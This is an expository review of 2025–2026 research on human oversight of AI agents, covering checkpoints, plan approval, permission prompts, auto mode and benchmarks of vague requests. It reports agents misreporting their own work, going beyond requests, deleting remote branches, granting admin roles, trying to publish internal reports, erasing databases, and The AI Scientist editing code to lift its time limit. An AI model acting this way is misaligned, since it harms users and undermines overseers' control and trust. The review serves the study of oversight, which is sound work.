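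A user who also checks after step 2 has two stretches of two steps, each with an expected time of 12.2 seconds. The table compares the schedules, and adds an agent whose steps are right 99% of the time:

| When the user checks | Steps 90% reliable | Steps 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 30.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| After step 2 and at the end | 24.4 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Only at the end | 27.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

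One check in the middle is best with the less reliable agent but wastes time with the more reliable one. The full model gives the same schedules for these numbers. For longer tasks, it works backwards from the last step, where the user always checks, and finds the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

The model counts only time. A user loses 20 seconds if the agent has to redo a search, but may lose the whole fare if it buys the wrong non-refundable ticket. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and other harms to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

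### Testing the schedule on 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped from a list, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error in each run, such as an out-of-stock item that the agent failed to replace.

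With the model's checkpoints, participants finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. They spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing problems and redoing work. Each check was 38% shorter because participants had to consider only the latest steps. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

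Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the planted error was near the beginning and by about 2% when it was in the middle. When the error came late, the checks increased the time by 4.5%.

The average saving is probably higher than people would get in ordinary use, even with an equally unreliable agent. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and extra checks could only have slowed those down. Participants also encountered an error in six of their seven runs, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent has been right for weeks.

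### Taking part in a spreadsheet's decisions

With a checkpoint, people know when to look but may still not know what to look for. To help with both, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent for Excel, which they describe in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Most of the team was from the University of Southern California, and one member was from Microsoft.

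Pista starts by showing its planned actions and an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as what to do with missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells involved and a short explanation. The user can ask a question or change only that step. If the change affects later steps, Pista creates a second version and keeps the first, so the user can compare them.

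Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. With Pista, participants explained in more detail what the agent had done and why. They felt more in control, and twelve felt more ownership of the result. Their corrections were shorter, averaging 13 words instead of 28.

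The finished work met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it provides little evidence of one. The number of issues found per session rose from 1.75 to 2.12 with Pista, but this count includes issues that the tool itself pointed out.

Sabouri and colleagues nevertheless report that taking part helped people catch errors they would have missed in a later review. One participant noticed a choice about conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values, and said they would not have thought to check it. Five said the list of decisions had flagged discrepancies they would otherwise have overlooked. Others found that the steps matched how they would have done the task, so they noticed departures from their own approach.

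This is plausible in a spreadsheet because a finished sheet displays numbers and hides the formulas behind them. A wrong assumption that was obvious when the agent wrote the formula can be invisible later. But participants cannot be sure what they would have missed, so a better test would plant the same error in both versions and count how many people find it.

Involvement may also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more, so they felt less need to check thoroughly, and they saw this as an advantage. If the agent explains nine steps well, the user may stop reading before reaching a mistake in the tenth.

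### Fewer problems, but similar trouble stopping them

The simulated tasks in these studies let researchers control the errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead observed 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The researchers compared four oversight strategies, some based on plans. The strategies differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

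Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people's success in stopping such actions once they became visible did not improve as much. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

These two results are consistent. Suppose an agent does something problematic in 30 of 100 tasks without an agreed plan and in 15 with one, and people stop a third of the problems in both cases. Then 20 problems get through without a plan and 10 with one, so planning halves the number that get through even though people are no better at stopping them.

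An agreed plan probably reduces problems because it leaves the agent fewer choices to make on its own. However, Chen and colleagues found that having the right controls was not enough to stop a problem during the work, because people also had to recognise when their judgement was needed. A plan approved ten minutes earlier does not show them when that moment has come, and the payment page for the consultant's 20:05 flight looks like any other payment page.

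### Plan-level and step-level control

Only He and colleagues tested plan editing and action checking separately in the same experiment, and neither clearly improved the average result. Editing could repair the currency plan, while checking actions could catch the wrong itinerary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three other systems in which agents did better with human involvement than alone, so the weak results here do not show that involvement is useless.

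How people feel about their own supervision is a poor guide to how well it works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers whose coding agents made planted mistakes, distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful and successful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). With Pista, perceived oversight improved much more than the result did. In the experiment by He and colleagues, involvement lowered people's confidence, and the result again changed little.

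Step-level control is better suited to faults like the wrong itinerary, because the agent has more information when it pauses partway through the task. An agent that plans before it searches cannot tell the consultant when the return flight lands, but one that pauses after the search could. A schedule of pauses that minimises time won't necessarily include that one before the purchase.

A checkpoint can also hide an error. Suppose the consultant confirms the flight without noticing when it lands. The model by Zhou and colleagues then treats the flight as correct, so if the user later notices a problem, the search for the error starts after the confirmation.

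### Whose task it was

Nearly all of these findings come from tasks the researchers assigned. The experiment by He and colleagues compared each result with a fixed sequence of correct actions. The main test by Zhou and colleagues used shopping lists and other set instructions. For the Pista study, a financial analytics expert confirmed that the tasks were unambiguous. Chen and colleagues worked on live websites, but observers can count only the problematic actions they recognise.

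In one of the requests in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, returning tomorrow night. The researchers counted the plan for this request as perfect. A real traveller would know whether the flights were for that meeting and might notice that they had typed the wrong day, but a participant could only check that the flights in the plan were for tomorrow.

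These experiments mainly test whether people read a plan and compare it with written instructions. Participants may do better than people judging their own plans because they have the instructions in front of them, or worse because they know the task less well and have less at stake. To measure how often requesters catch errors that only they can recognize, researchers could ask people to record their preferences for a trip they intend to take, have an agent plan it from a one-line request, and count how many conflicts between the plan and those preferences they notice.

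Of these studies, the small preliminary one by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to showing an error that only the requester could recognize. In two of the hotel bookings, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and the participants did not identify this as an error. The researchers considered the choice arguably worse but not objectively wrong, and limited their model to tasks where right and wrong are clear. An answer key could not have determined whether the hotel was a good or bad choice for someone who was actually going to stay there and pay the bill.

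## Records, interviews and incident reports from deployed agents

People who use an agent for their own work decide whether the result is right without needing an answer key. Companies log what these users approve, refuse and interrupt, and researchers have collected users' conversations with agents and asked people how they check the work. This evidence comes from real tasks, nearly all in programming, but it rarely includes what users failed to notice.

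### Commands and plans

Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August the figure was 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, although it thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and a user refuses 30. A careful user might refuse the 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless but unhelpful ones. A user who refuses 30 at random would stop 0.3 dangerous commands on average. Both have an approval rate of 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as in the study where paid testers missed most of the planted commands.

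An approval rate may be very high because most requests are harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so someone who refused every irreversible action and nothing else would have approved 99.2%. These figures are approximate because the model often lacked information about the wider system around an agent.

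The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may propose fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse, and many people started using Claude Code during 2026.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits, compared with 3% of permission prompts. One likely reason is that plans are rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents, contains 2,966 finished plans among almost 2 million agent actions, or about one in 670.

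Users may also see planning as their own job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

The 39% is not a detection rate, though, because developers may reject plans that contain no error. A developer who asked for a login page might decide only after reading the plan that users should be able to reset their passwords, and send it back. Others may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or only wanted to see one.

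A rejection that reveals an unstated wish is still a success for plan approval. But measuring how well requesters catch faults also requires knowing how many of the 61% of plans they approved contained something they would have objected to, and no usage record includes that number.

### Approval in advance

Approval rates exclude commands that users have chosen not to review. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The latter are almost as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

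At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. Someone who does this decides once about thousands of commands that the agent has not yet proposed. That may be sensible on a computer that holds nothing important, but nobody will see the command that overwrites a file only the user wanted to keep.

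New users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is all the work an agent does in response to one message. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

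This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who disliked the results may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session, so the two groups probably differ in more than experience. Interruptions also reflect only what users noticed, so they don't measure how much users missed.

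A model also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Only some of the missing context would have been known to the user alone, since a colleague or a document could often have supplied it.

Claude's own pauses look more like attempts to find out what the requester wants. When it stopped before finishing, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though these figures don't show whether it asked about the right things.

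Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What users correct afterwards

Users object far more often to finished work than to single commands. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, whose developers agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

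Users could read every prompt, approve 97% of commands, and still push back on 46% of results. An agent may run ten harmless commands in a turn and still build the wrong thing. Each permission prompt covers only one command, so the user may have no reason to object until the result appears.

Baumann and colleagues also found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action before the interruption was presenting a finished plan, although such presentations make up only 0.1% of agent actions. People evidently read plans and often redirect the agent before it changes any code.

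The sample leaves out many kinds of user. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and private business software is absent. Sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work entirely may also be missing. A language model decided what counted as pushback.

Many corrections have nothing to do with private wishes, since anyone can see that a button doesn't work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, sorted such complaints by type. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from *SWE-chat*, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. An episode could have more than one label:

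| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |

A third-party reviewer who can read the conversation could recognise when an agent has not followed an instruction. In one episode, the developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration.

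Failures that only the requester could recognize are more likely to be among the misread intentions. In 44% of those episodes, or about 12% of all complaints, the request left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, which means splitting up a long list. The agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled, but the developer wanted separate pages.

The 12% figure is a rough guide at best. Some of the gaps could have been filled from the project's files, and the model's labels for causes matched human experts' labels in only 72% of a test sample. The figure is also a share of complaints, so it leaves out faults that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

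Few of the complaints involved lasting damage. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only time and trust, and Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse. They warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because developers had to keep stepping in. Of the problems that the conversation showed were resolved, the agent fixed only 3% without a complaint.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

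Anthropic has compared the harm done under manual approval with that done in auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer. From May to June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

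Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level the company tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose users run the same number of sessions in manual and auto mode, and 10 sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag those 10 and 149 harmless sessions in manual mode, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag those 10 and 407 harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate is 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

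Users also chose their mode. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, so the people who turned it on may have been unusually skilled or doing different work. Anthropic had advised against using it as a substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have kept the riskiest work in the manual group.

"Manually approved" may also include commands that no person saw. Under manual approval, a command covered by one of the user's broad rules runs without a prompt. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside and sends those commands to the reviewer, which could explain part of the difference.

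The comparison agrees with the paid-tester study. In that study, the automated reviewer judged the same commands as the testers, so selection cannot explain why it did better. But neither the comparison nor the study shows how often an agent does something harmless that its user did not want.

### Automatic review becomes the default

By late 2026, many users no longer saw most permission prompts. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March for one type of subscription and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. Auto mode was still optional for large organisations in August, and in October Anthropic was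 promising to notify their administrators before changing the default.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option called Auto-review mode, which passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

When an automated reviewer reviews individual actions, requesters can still judge the plan, interrupt the work or check the result. They lose approval prompts that they mostly accepted, so the loss may be small. Still, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

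### How developers describe their own checking

Logs record that a person clicked "approve" but not why. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Of these developers, 12 used agents every day and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and divided large tasks into small ones, partly to have less to review and fix later. Some wrote the most important lines of code themselves when the agent repeatedly failed to do what they intended. Much of this work was revision, which supports the view that many rejected plans are early drafts of better ones.

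Developers found it hard to know how much to spell out. One kept telling agents to use Python, although that seemed obvious. Another gave the example of a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would write a fixed stop at T into the program, when a good solution would let the traveller set the length of the break. A third found it hard to turn scattered ideas into a coherent story in the 15 seconds it takes to write a prompt, and thought everyone probably had this problem.

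Several developers treated a plan as a faithful account of the work once they had agreed on it. One said they looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves time, but developers may overlook a mistake in the plan or a step where the agent departs from it. Developers rarely watched agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

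When reviewing code, the developers often relied on passing tests or skimmed for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit". That developer paid attention but had little basis for spotting a mistake. A requester can likewise know exactly what they want and still be unable to tell whether the code does it.

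Developers also took more care when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would expect them to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. An average approval rate combines people in both situations.

In the interviews, experienced users describe what they do, but the interviews don't measure how many mistakes they miss. Agents have also improved since mid-2025 and now take on longer tasks, which give users more to review and more reason to rely on the plan.

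### A right answer from the wrong method

In some work, the result can look right even when the agent ignored what the requester needed. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. Passi also helped analyse the developer interviews, so the two studies share a perspective.

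In one test, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the allowed margin and the team at first counted the task as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

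Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python numbers video frames from zero, while the scientific software MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

The lead researcher could check for larger mistakes at a glance, without reading the agent's log. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions. Reading a log can take much longer. Passi and Singh cite another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

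The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the request. With a minimal request, the agent had to guess the rest, and it did slightly worse in a small experiment. A detailed request took more computation and meant the scientists had already done part of the thinking, which one of them worried would "smuggle a solution" into the test. For ordinary users, the practical problem is that spelling out every detail removes much of the benefit of delegating.

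These cases come from tests in a single laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not count how often such errors occur. The agent missed that one fly cannot represent the group, which any trained member of the laboratory would have known, not just the requester. A stranger with the same request and result might still have approved it.

### Who could have stopped it

The same question, who knew enough to object, applies to documented incidents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents went too far and has published examples adapted from it. It has also described actions that auto mode blocked within the company. The table also includes a case from the biology laboratory and one from public conversation logs.

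| What the agent did | Described by | Who knew enough to object |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete them from a remote server | Anthropic | Anyone who saw the request and the command |
| Asked to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Anthropic | Anyone who saw that the agent had guessed |
| Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control | Anthropic | Anyone who saw the request and knew what the role allowed |
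| After an upload to an internal drive failed, tried to publish the report on a public site | Anthropic | Anyone who knew that the report was internal |
| Used one fly to represent a group | Passi and Singh | A colleague who knew the laboratory's method |
| Made a list load as the user scrolled instead of dividing it into pages | Tang and colleagues | Only the developer who made the request |

A reviewer can know enough to object to a plan without knowing what the agent should do instead. The reviewer can block the deletion of the branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, but only the user can say whether they meant just the copies on their own computer.

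"Cancel my job" is similar, except that records can help narrow down which job the user means. If the computer system lists who started each job, a reviewer with access to that list could rule out other people's jobs. If the user has two jobs with similar names, the list doesn't show which one they meant, so the agent has to ask.

The reviewer could do more with the billing request because the user had asked for read-only access. The reviewer could reject the administrative role, and the agent could choose a narrower one without learning anything new about the user.

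In two other widely reported cases, a reviewer would also have needed little or no private knowledge to spot the problem. An agent from the software company Replit erased databases, which Dhanorkar and colleagues cite as an example of an irreversible error in a live system. Almost anyone who saw such a command beforehand would have checked with the owner. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system called The AI Scientist with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. Passi and Singh use this case to show how an agent can reach a result by evading a constraint. Anyone who knew about the limit could have objected.

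The scrolling list is the only case in the table where a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. Another developer could have made the same request and been happy with the result. The mistake also did so little damage that nobody would have recorded it in an incident log.

Most of the cases involve faults that other people could recognise, but we can infer little from this about how common such faults are compared with those only the requester would notice. People report incidents when the damage is obvious to others, and Anthropic chose its examples of blocked actions to show auto mode working. A traveller who dislikes a flight that an agent booked has no incident to report, so such failures are more likely to appear as ordinary corrections in conversation logs, if the requester mentions them at all.

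## Tests that hide part of the request from the agent

A log of real work can show that a developer wanted separate pages and got a scrolling list, but not whether the agent could have known to ask. To test this, researchers take a task with a known answer, remove a detail or make it vague, and give the agent a way to ask about it. A simulated user, usually another language model with the missing detail in its instructions, answers the agent's questions. If the agent succeeds with the full request and fails with the altered one, the missing detail is the likely cause. The number of these failed tasks that the agent completes after asking shows how useful its questions are.

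### A spreadsheet with the colour left out

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, published in February, built 285 blurred requests from three existing sets of tasks: office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and jobs that require several online tools. In one office task, the agent has to create a formatted copy of a spreadsheet. The request contains two details that the agent cannot work out for itself, and the researchers hid them in three ways:

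| Version | Header cells | Cell values |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Sky blue (#87CEEB) | Horizontally centred |
| Deleted | "Change the background color" | "in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

An agent given the blurred request can choose a colour itself and fail, or ask which colour to use. The simulated user, GPT-4.1, has both the full and the blurred request and would reply with the colour code. Its instructions limit it to supplying the missing details, and it answers any other question by telling the agent to use its own judgement.

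To choose what to hide, a language model splits each request into details and rates each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would fail with the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Each detail's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by looking in the folder.

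Vague wording lowered success more than deleting details did. Across 233 candidate office requests, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of those with vague wording and 29.6% of those with details deleted. Pu and colleagues think that a phrase like "the file" leads the agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas a deletion may make it noticeable that something is missing. The 285 published requests use deletion, and few people would write something like "make sure all cell values are in their cells", so the published requests may be easier to recognise as incomplete than what people actually type.

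The researchers also discarded any blurred request that still read as a complete task. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" is cut to "find all users", an agent has no reason to question it. Discarding these requests makes the test fairer to agents, but it removes the cases most like the London trip. "Book my trip" also reads as a complete request, and an agent couldn't tell from it that the consultant's eyesight matters.

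### How much asking recovers

Pu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task and counted the task as a success if at least one attempt met all the requirements. The table shows average results across up to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Tasks | Full request | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
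| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop is weak evidence about vague requests in general, because the researchers chose the mix of requests. For example, half of the blurred online-tool requests were ones on which agents had failed in every trial. The share of the loss that agents recovered by asking questions is more informative. With online tools, that share was a little over half, even though the simulated user knew every missing detail and was always available.

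How much a model recovered depended on whether it asked questions. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its score stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain in percentage points by the number of questions. With online tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked far more questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. An agent that rarely asks can score high on this measure even if its gain is small. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the study, 0.24, on office work, where it asked in 18% of runs and gained less than 5 points.

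When GPT-5.2 had to write an explicit plan for its office tasks, it asked questions in 80% of runs, compared with 68% to 73% under three other prompting methods. Writing a plan may reveal gaps in the request. But even with the answers, the planning agent completed about 37% of the tasks, while the simplest version completed 40%.

These agents were also told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. They would rarely get this hint in ordinary use, and without it they would probably have asked less.

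### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents weigh a question against the interruption it causes. They described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different ways and ran it 300 times with each description. The gain here is the increase in the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed, which was 39.3% without questions.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain | Gain per question |
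|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The agent asked the very busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user, and the ones it dropped were mostly less useful. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the detail was easy to infer and the user was very busy. But it also dropped some useful questions, since the 142 extra questions it asked the waiting user added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each.

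Whether 0.06 points justifies an interruption depends on the person and the task, and the study doesn't measure how much the user's time is worth. A sentence about how busy someone is can evidently change how readily an agent asks questions. But an agent told that the consultant is busy may treat the arrival time as a minor detail and assume one that seems reasonable instead of asking.

### Six kinds of gap

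Huang, Li and colleagues compared what happens when different parts of a request are unclear in *AM-BENCH* (October 2026). They wrote a full version of 48 tasks and six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. They tested DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

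| Gap | Example | Asked a question | Finished the task | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full request | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | "Pick a suitable summary" of a file, when a line count is wanted | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | Names the file but not what to do with it | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | Mentions "available task sources" without identifying the right one | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
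| Missing context | Omits the source and how to submit the report | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | Forbids clearly secret material but presents a private profile as useful | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | Does not mention that the profile is off limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked questions most often when they had no goal, and least often when they could finish the job without an answer. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as with the full request, but they broke the unstated constraint every time they finished. The consultant's wish to avoid driving in the dark is this kind of constraint, because the agent can book a flight without knowing about it.

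The zero in the last row is harsh, though, because in one scheduling task the version without the constraint also told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, and the scoring then counted doing so as a violation. The 4.9% is more informative because it shows how rarely agents checked whether there was a rule they didn't know about.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the full request. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Even these gains are optimistic, because the researchers assumed that one reply restores everything the request left out.

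The harness affected how often agents asked questions as much as the model did. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. A requester who switches to another product built on the same model may therefore get far fewer questions.

### Wrong targets and possible damage

An unresolved gap in a request does the most harm when the agent can delete or change things that other people rely on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. Its 69 task families come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and include deleting old branches and restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or known behaviour of a tool.

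Every family has 32 versions of the same request. They differ in how clearly the request states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system (two levels). The most precise versions name a single object, and the least precise use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.

The agents ran without permission prompts, and a program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and an over-scope action if the agent did more than the task required. An over-scope action can involve the right object, for example when the agent uses a command that also affects other objects.

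Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 in five combinations with the coding tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. The table covers only the runs in which the agent acted:

| Outcome | Target named exactly | Vaguest target | Contained damage | Widespread damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
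| Over-scope action | 31.4% | 87.0% | 54.9% | 54.3% |

Depending on the combination, the agent acted on a wrong target, took an over-scope action or did both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across all runs, including those in which it did nothing, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

A vague target greatly changed how often agents acted, but the amount of possible damage barely did. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when damage would be contained and 64.0% when it could spread. In the formula for when a review is worthwhile, the benefit of asking grows in proportion to the possible harm, but these agents hardly responded to that harm.

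Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. A warning about a live system signals danger but doesn't point to a missing fact, so it doesn't lead to a question. The comparison is a fairly weak test because it has only two levels and all the cues are in the wording of the request, but the result was similar in all five combinations.

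How often agents asked varied widely between models here too. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode (31.8% and 10.5%). Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. All three models were small or have since been surpassed by newer ones, so the rates may not hold for the strongest agents of late 2026.

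A third-party reviewer could stop many of these errors, as with "cancel my job", by noticing that several objects fit the request. The reviewer would see fewer such signs when a personal preference has been left out.

### Personal preferences on a phone

In October, researchers from Ohio State University and Apple released *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 130 everyday phone tasks for an invented person called Jordan Avery. The simulated phone has 26 apps, and the agent receives a history of 3,051 things Jordan has done, such as restaurant bookings, payments and messages.

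The agent can infer some missing details from the history and has to ask Jordan for the others. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past bookings identify the restaurant, but the history doesn't give the time or the number of guests. A simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, has both details and provides them if the agent asks.

Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It got 76.3% of the details in the history right, and 51.3% of those it had to ask about. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 67.5% and 21.1% right, respectively.

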